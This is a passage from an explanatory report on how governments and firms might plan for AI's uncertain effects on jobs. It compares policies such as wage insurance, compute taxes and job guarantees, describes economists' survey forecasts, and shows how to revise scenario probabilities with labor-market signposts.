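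Money also doesn't replace the other things people get from work. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 67 percent said a future in which most people had no traditional job would be mostly bad. Asked how people should then get an income, 39 percent chose a guaranteed public job and 31 percent a monthly payment. The Works Progress Administration is a precedent for large-scale public employment, with about 3 million American workers at its peak in the 1930s. Construction now needs more skill and machinery than it did then, so Dynan and colleagues suggest public jobs caring for children and older people instead.

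Taxes on capital matter more under replacement because the government would otherwise lose revenue as income moves from wages to profits. Dynan and colleagues assume that the additional capital income in their severe case is taxed at about 15 percent, compared with an average of 25.9 percent on all income of the richest fifth. A higher rate on capital would pay for help to displaced workers, but it would also discourage investment and lead some capital to move abroad. In Korinek and colleagues' model of 2030, the average wage rises in the extreme case only if capital grows quickly, so a tax that slowed the building of data centers could hurt the workers it is meant to help.

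A compute tax is a tax on the computing that AI uses. In the version Karger and colleagues asked economists about, an organization pays $50 for each megawatt-hour of electricity its AI uses above 100,000 megawatt-hours a year, and consumers receive the money. A data center that draws 100 megawatts all year would owe about $39 million. The United States uses roughly 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, and the median economist expects AI to account for 4 percent of that in 2030. At that level, the tax would raise at most $8 billion a year, or about $30 per adult. It might slow automation slightly, but it could not support many people who had lost their jobs.

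Wider ownership could take the form of a public fund that buys shares, or individual accounts that hold them. Dynan and colleagues see three advantages over a tax. A later government would find it harder to give away the shares than to cut a tax rate. People might regard the income as something they had earned, not as redistribution. And companies that work hard to avoid taxes do so to pay their shareholders more, and the public would be among those shareholders. But a government that borrows to buy shares would still owe the debt if the shares fell. Like the claims handler who wants to insure herself with shares, it would also need to buy early. If it waits until investors expect replacement, the price will already include much of the gain.

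### Amplification: help with changing jobs

Under amplification, most people keep working, but many have to change tasks, employers or occupations. Wage insurance replaces part of the pay they lose if they take a worse-paid job. If a claims handler who earned $60,000 finds new work at $44,000, a program that covers half the difference would pay her $8,000 a year for, say, two years. This gives her a reason to return to work sooner, because the payments begin when she starts a job, which is when unemployment benefits stop.

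The United States had such a program for workers over 50 who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Hyman, Kovak and Leive, whose study Karger and colleagues cite, found that it shortened unemployment by nearly four months and raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000. Its authorization has lapsed, and nobody who lost a job after June 2022 can join. If a similar program covered job losses from AI, officials would struggle to tell whether AI, trade or bad management had caused someone to lose her job. Covering everyone who is laid off avoids this problem but costs more. It can also seem unfair that one of two colleagues on the same pay receives a supplement because she used to earn more.

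Retraining has a mixed record. Training under the same trade program raised workers' earnings over the following decade, but the annual gain faded by the end of it, partly because the new skills became obsolete too. Tawil notes that courses in technical and health subjects tend to work better than courses in sales or service, but technical jobs are among the most exposed to AI. The programs with large and lasting gains choose applicants carefully, train them for work that local employers need done and support them along the way. Short courses that people can repeat are probably safer than a two-year degree in a skill that AI may soon have.

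Portable benefits, such as a pension, an insurance policy or a training account, belong to workers and stay with them between jobs. Many Americans get health insurance through their employer, so they can risk losing it if they leave a shrinking occupation. Portable benefits remove part of the risk of changing jobs, but they don't create jobs for workers to move to.

None of this helps people who never got a first job. If AI does the simple work that used to pay for a beginner's training, a government could subsidize training places. Brynjolfsson's essay favors either public training or incentives for employers to provide it. It cites an estimate that companies may need to spend nine dollars on skills and other intangible investments for every dollar they spend on machine learning.

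### New capabilities: research, testing and approval

Government research funding helps most where an inventor can't keep the gains, as with a mathematical method that anyone can copy. But if AI already supplies plenty of ideas, the shortage will be in testing. In the hypothetical drug schedule, halving testing time would save five years, compared with only six months for halving approval time. A government that expects new capabilities should therefore consider paying for laboratories, trial nurses and hospital networks that can recruit patients quickly.

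Slow approval is a bigger problem for products that change faster than the rules. If a regulator takes a year to approve a version of a diagnostic program, its maker may have already replaced that version. The appliedAI Institute proposes fast-track rules for AI in healthcare, along with test sites where schools, hospitals and energy suppliers can build services around AI without their old procedures. Burlington, Vermont, used AI to speed up its own approvals, cutting the time for a permit from 15 weeks to between 5 and 7.

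Faster approval does more harm than good if it comes from weaker tests. This scenario could also require some of the same measures as replacement, since new products may employ few people.

### Borrowing against a boom

Economic growth may not be enough to pay for these policies. The Congressional Budget Office projects that American federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in three decades. Dynan and colleagues estimate that if AI added half a percentage point a year to productivity growth and everyone's income rose in proportion, debt would be lower than projected by 39 percent of GDP, but still far above today's level.

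Most of that improvement may not happen. About 30 of the 39 points come from a projection that spending on programs such as pensions and defense will grow more slowly than the economy, but in the past Congress has kept much of this spending roughly stable relative to GDP.

The effect of growth on public debt also depends on who receives the income. In the severe case, AI adds twice as much to productivity growth, but debt falls by only 49 percent of GDP, because the new income goes to capital, which the government taxes lightly. If labor and capital in the richest fifth shared it, debt would fall by 94 percent of GDP. A finance ministry that borrows in expectation of a boom could therefore get less revenue than it expects because of how the income is divided, even if AI improves quickly, and if AI has little effect, the boom would not come at all.

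### How economists and the public rated six policies

Karger and colleagues asked respondents to forecast the effects of six policies by 2030 and to say whether the country should adopt them. Each pair of numbers in the table shows economists' median forecasts in percentage points, first under the AI progress they expect and then under rapid progress.

| Policy and funding | Yearly growth | Labor force participation | Economists in favor | Public in favor |
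|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining: up to $25,000 a year for two years, from a 0.5% payroll tax | +0.1 / +0.2 | +0.5 / +1 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment insurance: 75% of old pay for 18 months, plus wage insurance, from higher employer taxes | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| "Manhattan Project" for AI: about $120 billion a year, from a 0.7% value-added tax | +0.3 / +0.2 | 0 / 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% |
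| Basic income: $1,000 a month, from a 15% value-added tax | 0 / 0 | −2 / −2 | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Compute tax: $50 per megawatt-hour | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Job guarantee: at least $15 an hour with benefits, from a 0.5% value-added tax | 0 / 0 | +1 / +2 | 13.7% | 57.1% |

One percentage point of labor force participation is about 2.76 million people, according to Karger and colleagues. The job guarantee would bring the most people into the labor force but has the least support among economists, so they evidently care about more than the two measures in the table. Many of them expect it to pay for make-work and draw people away from more productive jobs. They expect better unemployment insurance to change neither measure, but most of them want it, some because it makes people's lives more stable.

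The job guarantee also looks underfunded. If a 0.7 percent tax raises $120 billion, a 0.5 percent tax raises about $86 billion. A full-time job at $15 an hour costs $31,200 a year in wages, so the money would pay for at most 2.8 million jobs, and fewer once benefits, materials and supervisors are included. The economists expect about that many people to join the labor force because of the program, and many who are already unemployed or badly paid would also apply.

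More members of the public favored than opposed each of the six policies. The gap between the public and economists is widest for the job guarantee, at 43 percentage points. Their forecasts explain little of this gap, because both groups made similar predictions about who would work. They probably disagree about how much a guaranteed job is worth.

Karger and colleagues asked economists, without specifying a scenario, which policies they supported. The 37.4 percent who supported a basic income therefore does not measure how many would want one if replacement arrived. Several economists warned that in a rapid future AI might improve faster than people could retrain. The economists' ranking of policies is best read as evidence of what they would support in the moderate future, which they consider most likely.

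Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that AI's effects will be uneven, so workforce policy should be targeted and adaptive instead of sweeping. If claims handlers are losing work while hospitals can't find nurses, a payment to every adult spends most of the money on people whom AI hasn't hurt. A targeted program can also redirect its money when job losses move to another occupation. The case for targeting weakens as the losses spread. Targeting also depends on identifying the right people, and a graduate whom nobody hired has no lost job to report.

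### What governments and companies proposed in 2026

The median economist thought all six policies were unlikely to become law by the end of 2026. The median estimates were 15 percent for the Manhattan Project, 10 percent each for retraining and unemployment insurance, 6.6 percent for the compute tax, and less than 1 percent for each of the other two.

AI companies have proposed more. In April, OpenAI's paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* suggested taxes on robots, public wealth funds and a shorter working week, according to the blog post *The Companies Disrupting Your Job Are Now Proposing Rules to Protect It*. The post calls part of the paper a "policymercial", meaning advertising presented as policy analysis. A company that sells AI would prefer measures that share the gains to ones that limit its sales, though a robot tax would cost it or its customers money.

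Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, has warned billionaires that if they don't support a well-designed progressive tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman backed a California proposal to take 5 percent of billionaires' wealth over five years, whether or not it came from AI.

The American government has mainly promoted AI and begun to measure its effects. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, it told the Department of Labor to set up a research hub on AI and the workforce. The trade program is the closest thing the country has had to insurance against losing an occupation, but Congress had still not revived it when Dynan and colleagues published their paper in July 2026.

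### Measures for every scenario

A government that doesn't know which scenario is coming can start with no-regret actions, which make sense in every scenario, and prepare the rest. The appliedAI Institute divides its proposals for Europe this way. It lists 20 measures for every projection of AI progress and 13 that depend on the projection, although its summary gives the totals as 19 and 12.

The measures that apply under every projection include a retraining platform organized by job role, a Europe-wide study of which tasks AI can do, centers of AI expertise inside government, and faster public purchasing, which now takes 12 to 24 months for a large computer system. Most of the conditional measures, including the healthcare fast track, apply if AI keeps improving at its present pace or faster, which the institute considers 95 percent likely. A few, such as contingency plans for severe job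 losses and emergency replacements for taxes on wages, apply mainly if progress accelerates, which the institute considers 45 percent likely.

The distinction between no-regret and conditional measures is useful, but the institute applies it loosely. A measure with a 95 percent chance of being necessary is hardly conditional. A no-regret measure must have benefits that exceed its costs in every scenario, and the institute gives no costs. A study of exposed tasks is cheap and probably meets that standard. The no-regret list also includes "moonshots" to develop new European AI designs, which could cost billions and produce nothing if progress stalls. A government might still want to fund them, but they don't fit the label.

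Tawil's list is shorter and easier to defend. He recommends better data on how businesses use AI, since the main official survey measures whether they have adopted it but not how much they use it. He also wants trials of wage insurance and short training courses in the occupations most likely to lose jobs. Trade and older technologies will keep displacing people even if AI does little, so the lessons from the trials will be useful anyway. A small program that already has staff, forms and a record of its mistakes can also grow much faster than one that starts in a crisis.

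### Triggers

A trigger is a rule that starts or widens a program when a stated measure crosses a threshold. In two examples from Dynan and colleagues, wage insurance and training could begin if unemployment stayed above a set level, and a public fund could start buying shares if capital's share of income rose past a certain point.

The main argument for triggers is speed. When Chinese imports cost many Americans their jobs in the 2000s, much of the policy debate took place after the damage had become hard to reverse. A trigger lets legislators settle the argument beforehand, while nobody knows exactly who will win and lose. This matters especially under replacement, because the owners of capital could use their new wealth to block a tax or a public fund. A program with a trigger also costs little if nobody ends up needing it.

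American unemployment insurance has used triggers since 1970 to extend benefits when unemployment rises. Most states normally pay benefits for up to 26 weeks. The basic federal rule adds up to 13 weeks when at least 5 percent of a state's insured workers are claiming regular benefits and that rate is at least 20 percent above its average in the same weeks of the previous two years.

The second condition can end the extra help too early. Suppose the rate in one state jumps from 2.5 to 5.5 percent and stays there. In the first year, the rate is more than double the average of the two previous years, and in the second it is still 37 percent above the new average. By the third year the average is also 5.5 percent, so the extra weeks stop even though just as many people are out of work. After this problem appeared in the slow recovery from the 2008 recession, Congress temporarily let states compare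 the rate with three earlier years instead of two. It also passed separate emergency benefits in 2008 and 2020, so the trigger did not remove the need for new legislation.

The rate also leaves out people who have used up their regular benefits and those who never qualified, including most first-time job seekers. A program for AI that copied this rule could miss the beginners who seem to suffer first.

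A trigger based on ordinary unemployment has a similar weakness. In Korinek and colleagues' model, unemployment would pass 6 percent only in the extreme case, even though AI also mostly replaces people in the substantial case. A trigger set at a labor share of 57 percent would respond in both cases, but statisticians revise labor share figures for years.

The opposite risk is a false alarm, because an ordinary recession can push unemployment above 6 percent. A false alarm does little harm if it starts wage insurance, since people who lose their jobs in a recession also need help, but a recession is a worse reason to start buying shares for a permanent fund. Triggers therefore suit programs that a government can easily expand and shrink. They also work better if help grows in steps with the measure, so that a small error in the data doesn't make the difference between full help and none.

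### How policy changes the odds

Policy also affects which scenario occurs. Brynjolfsson argues that American tax law favors automation. He imagines two companies that each use AI to make a profit of $1 billion, one with a thousand workers and one with none. Both pay corporate tax, but only the company with workers pays payroll taxes, and its workers pay income tax. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. The 1986 tax reform had made the two rates equal.

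The insurers from the earlier example show that a change in taxes can prevent automation only if the automation would save little. A claim handled by a person costs them $21, including $20 to employ her. If that $20 includes payroll taxes of 15 percent and the employer saved all of them, abolishing the taxes would cut the total to about $18.40. The small insurer, whose AI costs $20 per claim after the fall in setup costs, would keep its handlers. The large insurer would still switch, because its AI costs $12 per claim.

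Managers have their own reasons to automate. Labor is usually the largest item in the budget, and a company can cut costs by itself, whereas higher sales depend on customers. Putting a machine into an existing process and comparing the results is also simpler than redesigning the whole business. Brynjolfsson wants to remove the excess incentives to automate, for instance by taxing wages no more heavily than capital income, rather than slow the technology down.

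Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb doubt that steering research away from machines that imitate people would help. If an AI that copies a doctor's diagnosis lets nurses do more, a rule against developing it would protect doctors but hold nurses back, and an official can't easily tell in advance which effect will be larger. This is a strong objection to having officials choose technologies, but a weaker one to changing taxes. Brynjolfsson largely agrees, and notes in a footnote that complements and substitutes can be hard to tell apart in practice. He prefers broad tax and training incentives partly because they leave the choice of technology to companies.

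Other rules affect the odds of each scenario more directly. If regulators let AI clear mammograms alone, Mitchell Katz can try to replace radiologists with it, but if they require a doctor to read every scan, the same software can only amplify the doctor's work. Whether nurses can use AI to make diagnoses also depends on both the law and the technology.

The probabilities therefore depend partly on government decisions, so a government can't take them as given the way a hospital or an investor reasonably can. In the running example, replacement has a 25 percent chance if AI progress is moderate. If better taxes and training cut that to 20 percent, the overall probability of replacement would fall from 21 to 19 percent. That change is small and well within the estimate's error, but it would affect a whole country's workers.

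A government should ask which policies a published forecast already assumes. Lascelles gives his dystopian scenario a probability of only 3 percent because he expects governments to step in. A finance minister who cited that figure as a reason to do nothing would undermine the assumption behind it.

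## Watching which scenario is arriving and revising the probabilities

Governments, employers and investors can revise their probabilities as evidence arrives, but for the next year or so most of it will fit more than one scenario.

### Why the paths look alike until 2028

In Korinek and colleagues' model, the modest, substantial and extreme cases start from the same point in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. AI's reach and use follow S-shaped curves that rise slowly before they steepen. Those curves imply the following shares of the economy's work done by AI.

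| Case | Mid-2026 | Start of 2027 | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.2% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 2.6% | 7.5% | 30% |

By the start of 2027, AI has raised productivity by roughly 0.3 percent in the modest case and 0.8 percent in the extreme one. An ordinary good or bad year for the economy could hide that gap. The job market would still look normal in both cases, so a normal job market is little reason to lower the probability of replacement.

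Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. These are inputs to the model, and they differ between its cases sooner than the results do. By the start of 2028, AI does more than three times as much work in the extreme case as in the modest one. Measures of how people use AI should therefore give an earlier warning than measures of income.

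### Six signposts

A signpost is an observable measure, chosen in advance, that is more likely to take a certain value under one scenario than under another.

| Signpost | Where to find it | Latest reading | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation share | Anthropic's records of Claude use | 45% of chats in November 2025 | Replacement from amplification |
| Firms' adoption | Census Bureau survey, every two weeks | 25.0% of firms on November 1, 2026 | Little effect from the other three |
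| Job-finding after a job loss | Monthly household survey | Larger fall in exposed occupations | Replacement from amplification |
| Pay relative to productivity | Wage surveys, but no regular data on output by occupation | Mixed | Replacement from amplification, if read together with employment |
| Labor share | National accounts | 53% in the second quarter of 2026 | Replacement from the rest, but late |
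| Revenue from new products | No official source | Unknown | New capabilities from the rest |

In November 2025, people handed the whole task to Claude in 45 percent of chats and worked on it with Claude in 52 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. Anthropic (2026) reported that by February, collaboration had risen slightly in chat and automation had fallen sharply in the API, the service through which companies build Claude into their own software. API automation had started from a high level, with Anthropic classifying 77 percent of business use as automated in September 2025.

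This looks like amplification, but work is also moving between products. Anthropic's June report (2026) compared people who used Claude to write blog posts. In chat, the median conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while in Claude Code, a tool built for programmers, the median session contained a single human prompt. Suppose that 45 percent of work in chat and 75 percent elsewhere is automated. If the share of work done outside chat grows from a fifth to a half, the overall automation share rises from 51 to 60 percent. A planner who followed only chat would miss this increase, because the share within each product stays the same.

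Adoption is easier to follow. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* shows that the share of American firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. That was faster than firms had predicted. In the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December to early May, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months.

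Averaged over three surveys at a time, adoption grew by about 13 percent in the 12 weeks to late September. In the model, the share of suitable work that people do with AI grows over 12 weeks from mid-2026 by 5 percent in the modest case, 11 percent in the substantial one and 16 percent in the extreme one. If use grows in step with the number of firms using AI, the pace so far is closest to the substantial case. The comparison is rough, because a firm counts as a user whether it automates a department or drafts one email, and the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

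Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on whom a survey asks. At the end of 2025, 18 percent of firms used AI, but *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the figure at 32 percent when larger firms are given more weight. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a survey in which about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work. A planner should pick one series and watch its growth. Even then, adoption is weak evidence of whether replacement, amplification or new capabilities is arriving, because firms use AI in all three scenarios.

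Job-finding is more informative because, under amplification, people who lose exposed jobs should find similar ones fairly quickly. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they aren't losing jobs faster. If 1 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and the share of unemployed people who find work each month drops from 25 to 20 percent, unemployment rises from 3.8 to 4.8 percent without more layoffs.

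*Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovickova and Macaluso, 2026) also finds larger declines in highly exposed occupations. Goldman Sachs estimates that displaced workers aged 35 and over take about five weeks longer to find a job, and that the new job is often exposed to AI too (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). Companies' accounts fit this pattern. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

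By contrast, an earlier study by the Economic Innovation Group, EIG (2025), found that unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers between 2022 and early 2025, and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. The newer studies may differ partly because they include later months and partly because they measure exposure differently.

Pay is harder to interpret because the evidence conflicts. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) reports a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. It estimates the lost income at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. Payroll records instead show fewer young workers and little change in base pay. Total payroll, the measure in the test for 2035, would capture either kind of loss.

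The productivity half of this signpost is visible only inside individual firms. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that the company produced more code per person and closed more sales per representative as its use of AI agents grew. By August, agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked, and junior positions made up a smaller share of technical hiring. If pay fell behind output there, that alone wouldn't prove replacement, because owners can also keep most of the gains under amplification.

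For now, the labor share hardly helps to tell the scenarios apart, because it was shrinking before AI could have had much effect and falls by only 0.6 points by 2030 in the modest case. Axios reports a record low of 53 percent, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 57 percent threshold in the test for 2035. The test uses a measure that puts the share at about 60 percent today, and the equivalent threshold on the measure Axios uses would be about 50 percent.

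Nobody publishes the revenue from products that did not exist before, but drug trials are a partial substitute. O'Reilly counts more than 173 AI-discovered drugs in clinical development, with 15 to 20 due to enter final-stage trials in 2026. The number that succeed will matter more than the number in trials, and sales will come years later.

Unemployment, the figure most people watch, is one of the weakest signposts, because it leaves its historical range only in Anthropic's fastest-growing scenarios.

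### Three disputes and the data that could settle them

Anton Shenk, a researcher at the think tank RAND, argues in AI Frontiers that policymakers should treat rival forecasts as hypotheses and watch the data on which the forecasts differ. He proposes a test for each of three disputes.

For tasks that lack a clear measure of success, such as teaching teenagers, Shenk would look at wages. If copywriters' wages fall while those of nurses and teachers hold up, he would conclude that AI handles only the easier tasks. If wage gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining could explain, he would conclude that AI is mastering the hard ones too. This test is ambiguous. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme case, AI does no physical work, but wage gaps could still shrink because pay falls in office and professional work and rises for builders and cooks.

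Shenk recommends watching AI adoption in regulated sectors, especially healthcare, to see how much regulation and liability slow it. In early October, 27.6 percent of health and social care businesses used AI, compared with 24.6 percent of all firms. This is evidence against a general barrier to adoption in the sector. But the survey counts AI use in any business function, so a clinic that uses AI for billing counts as much as one that uses it for diagnosis, where the rules are strictest. Nursing homes and other residential facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices.

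To find out whether AI can automate innovation, he suggests tracking patents per dollar of research spending, the time from project start to patent filing, and the success rate of clinical trials. The most important sign would be research output that grows with computing power instead of the number of researchers. In May he saw no upturn in scientific productivity and judged that the skeptics were "winning on points". AI has since proved major conjectures in mathematics, which weakens the skeptics' case that it can't produce new ideas, but patents and trials are still better evidence about products.

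### Working through one update

Suppose that by the end of 2029 employment in a published list of exposed occupations has fallen while their output has risen. The planner estimates how likely this evidence would be under each scenario. These likelihoods are invented for this example and don't have to add up to 1. She then applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each scenario's current probability by its likelihood and dividing by the sum of these products.

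| Scenario | Before | Likelihood | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 21% | 0.6 | 0.126 | 47.2% |
| Amplification | 42% | 0.2 | 0.084 | 31.5% |
| New capabilities | 10% | 0.3 | 0.030 | 11.2% |
| Little effect | 27% | 0.1 | 0.027 | 10.1% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.267 | 100% |

Replacement began half as likely as amplification. The evidence is three times as likely under replacement as under amplification, so replacement is now one and a half times as likely as amplification. The evidence is also possible if AI has little effect, since companies could have moved the jobs abroad.

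If the planner looks for this pattern and does not find it, she should lower the probability of replacement to about 11 percent. If she had looked in 2027, the likelihoods would have been much closer together, say 0.25, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.15. Finding the pattern would then have raised the probability of replacement only to 27 percent, and not finding it would have lowered it only to 20 percent.

Automation is now the best choice for the company that could afford only one project. With the new probabilities and the same payoffs, its expected value is about $3.5 million, compared with $2.5 million for tools and training and $1.6 million for new products. Automation stays ahead as long as the likelihood of the evidence under replacement is above about 0.35, so the planner's guess of 0.6 could be much too high without changing the decision. If the company has already bought the tools, switching to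 automation is worthwhile only if it costs less than the $1 million difference.

The decision on the training intake is closer. The probability of replacement is just below the 50 percent break-even, so keeping the intake costs $2 million and stopping it has an expected cost of $2.11 million. If the likelihood were 0.7 instead of 0.6, the probability of replacement would rise to 51 percent and stopping would be slightly cheaper. The half-size intake avoids this close choice because its expected cost is only $1.53 million.

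The planner might next learn that job-finding in exposed occupations has also slowed. If she used the same likelihoods again, the probability of replacement would rise to 73 percent. But employers who need fewer people both shrink their staff and hire more slowly, so the two signposts partly measure the same event. She should ask how surprising the slower job-finding would be given what she already knows, which usually leads to a much smaller revision.

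### How monitoring goes wrong

A weak economy can look like replacement. When interest rates rise, companies postpone new projects and need fewer programmers and designers, many of whom work in occupations exposed to AI. The San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* lists technology downsizing, management restructuring and cuts to government contractors, alongside AI, as possible causes of the decline in job-finding. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* adds excessive hiring during the pandemic and, for new PhDs, federal hiring freezes and delayed research grants.

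Comparing exposed and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month helps separate the effect of AI from that of a general slump, which affects both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such shocks in a November 2025 version of their payroll study and still found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations. This method doesn't remove a shock that affects only programmers, so it also helps to compare the pattern with earlier downturns. The San Francisco Fed notes that job-finding fell more evenly across education groups during the 2007–09 recession than it has recently.

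Companies can also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. O'Reilly cites Deutsche Bank analysts who expected this "AI redundancy washing" to be a significant feature of 2026. Companies have an incentive to do it, since Block's share price rose 20 percent when it credited AI for its layoffs. A planner should ignore the stated reason and check a year later whether the company produces as much as before with fewer people, and whether it has quietly hired replacements.

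Government surveys are also better evidence than announcements to shareholders, because firms have little to gain from impressing the Census Bureau. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that when the Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months, 2.3 percent said it had increased, 2.0 percent said it had decreased and 95.7 percent reported no change. The answers were similar two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. These results don't rule out weaker hiring, which managers may not attribute to AI.

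Anyone who chooses the threshold after seeing the data can find support for almost any scenario. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) describes 18 exposed occupations in which employment fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. The decline is larger without medical secretaries and assistants, a fast-growing occupation in the group. The planner should therefore publish the list of occupations, the data series, the threshold, the date and the likelihoods before the results arrive.

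She also needs a rule for when the source changes its question. The Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and in November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that the share of large firms answering yes rose from about 12 percent in September 2025 to about 30 percent the following February. Much of that jump probably came from the new wording. In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. The safest rule is to start a new series at each change and compare growth only within a series.

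The users of one AI product may not resemble other workers. People in computer and mathematical occupations make up about 30 percent of the respondents in Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but only 4 percent of American employment. Edlich and Slok's wage estimates rely on Claude data alone. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) used public ChatGPT conversations and found that people used AI for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only 0.4 percent of occupations, compared with 4 percent in an earlier study of Claude. The ChatGPT sample was smaller and included some conversations with much older models. Neither figure describes the whole economy. A planner can wait to change her probabilities until the same trend appears in data from at least two AI companies and in a representative survey of workers.
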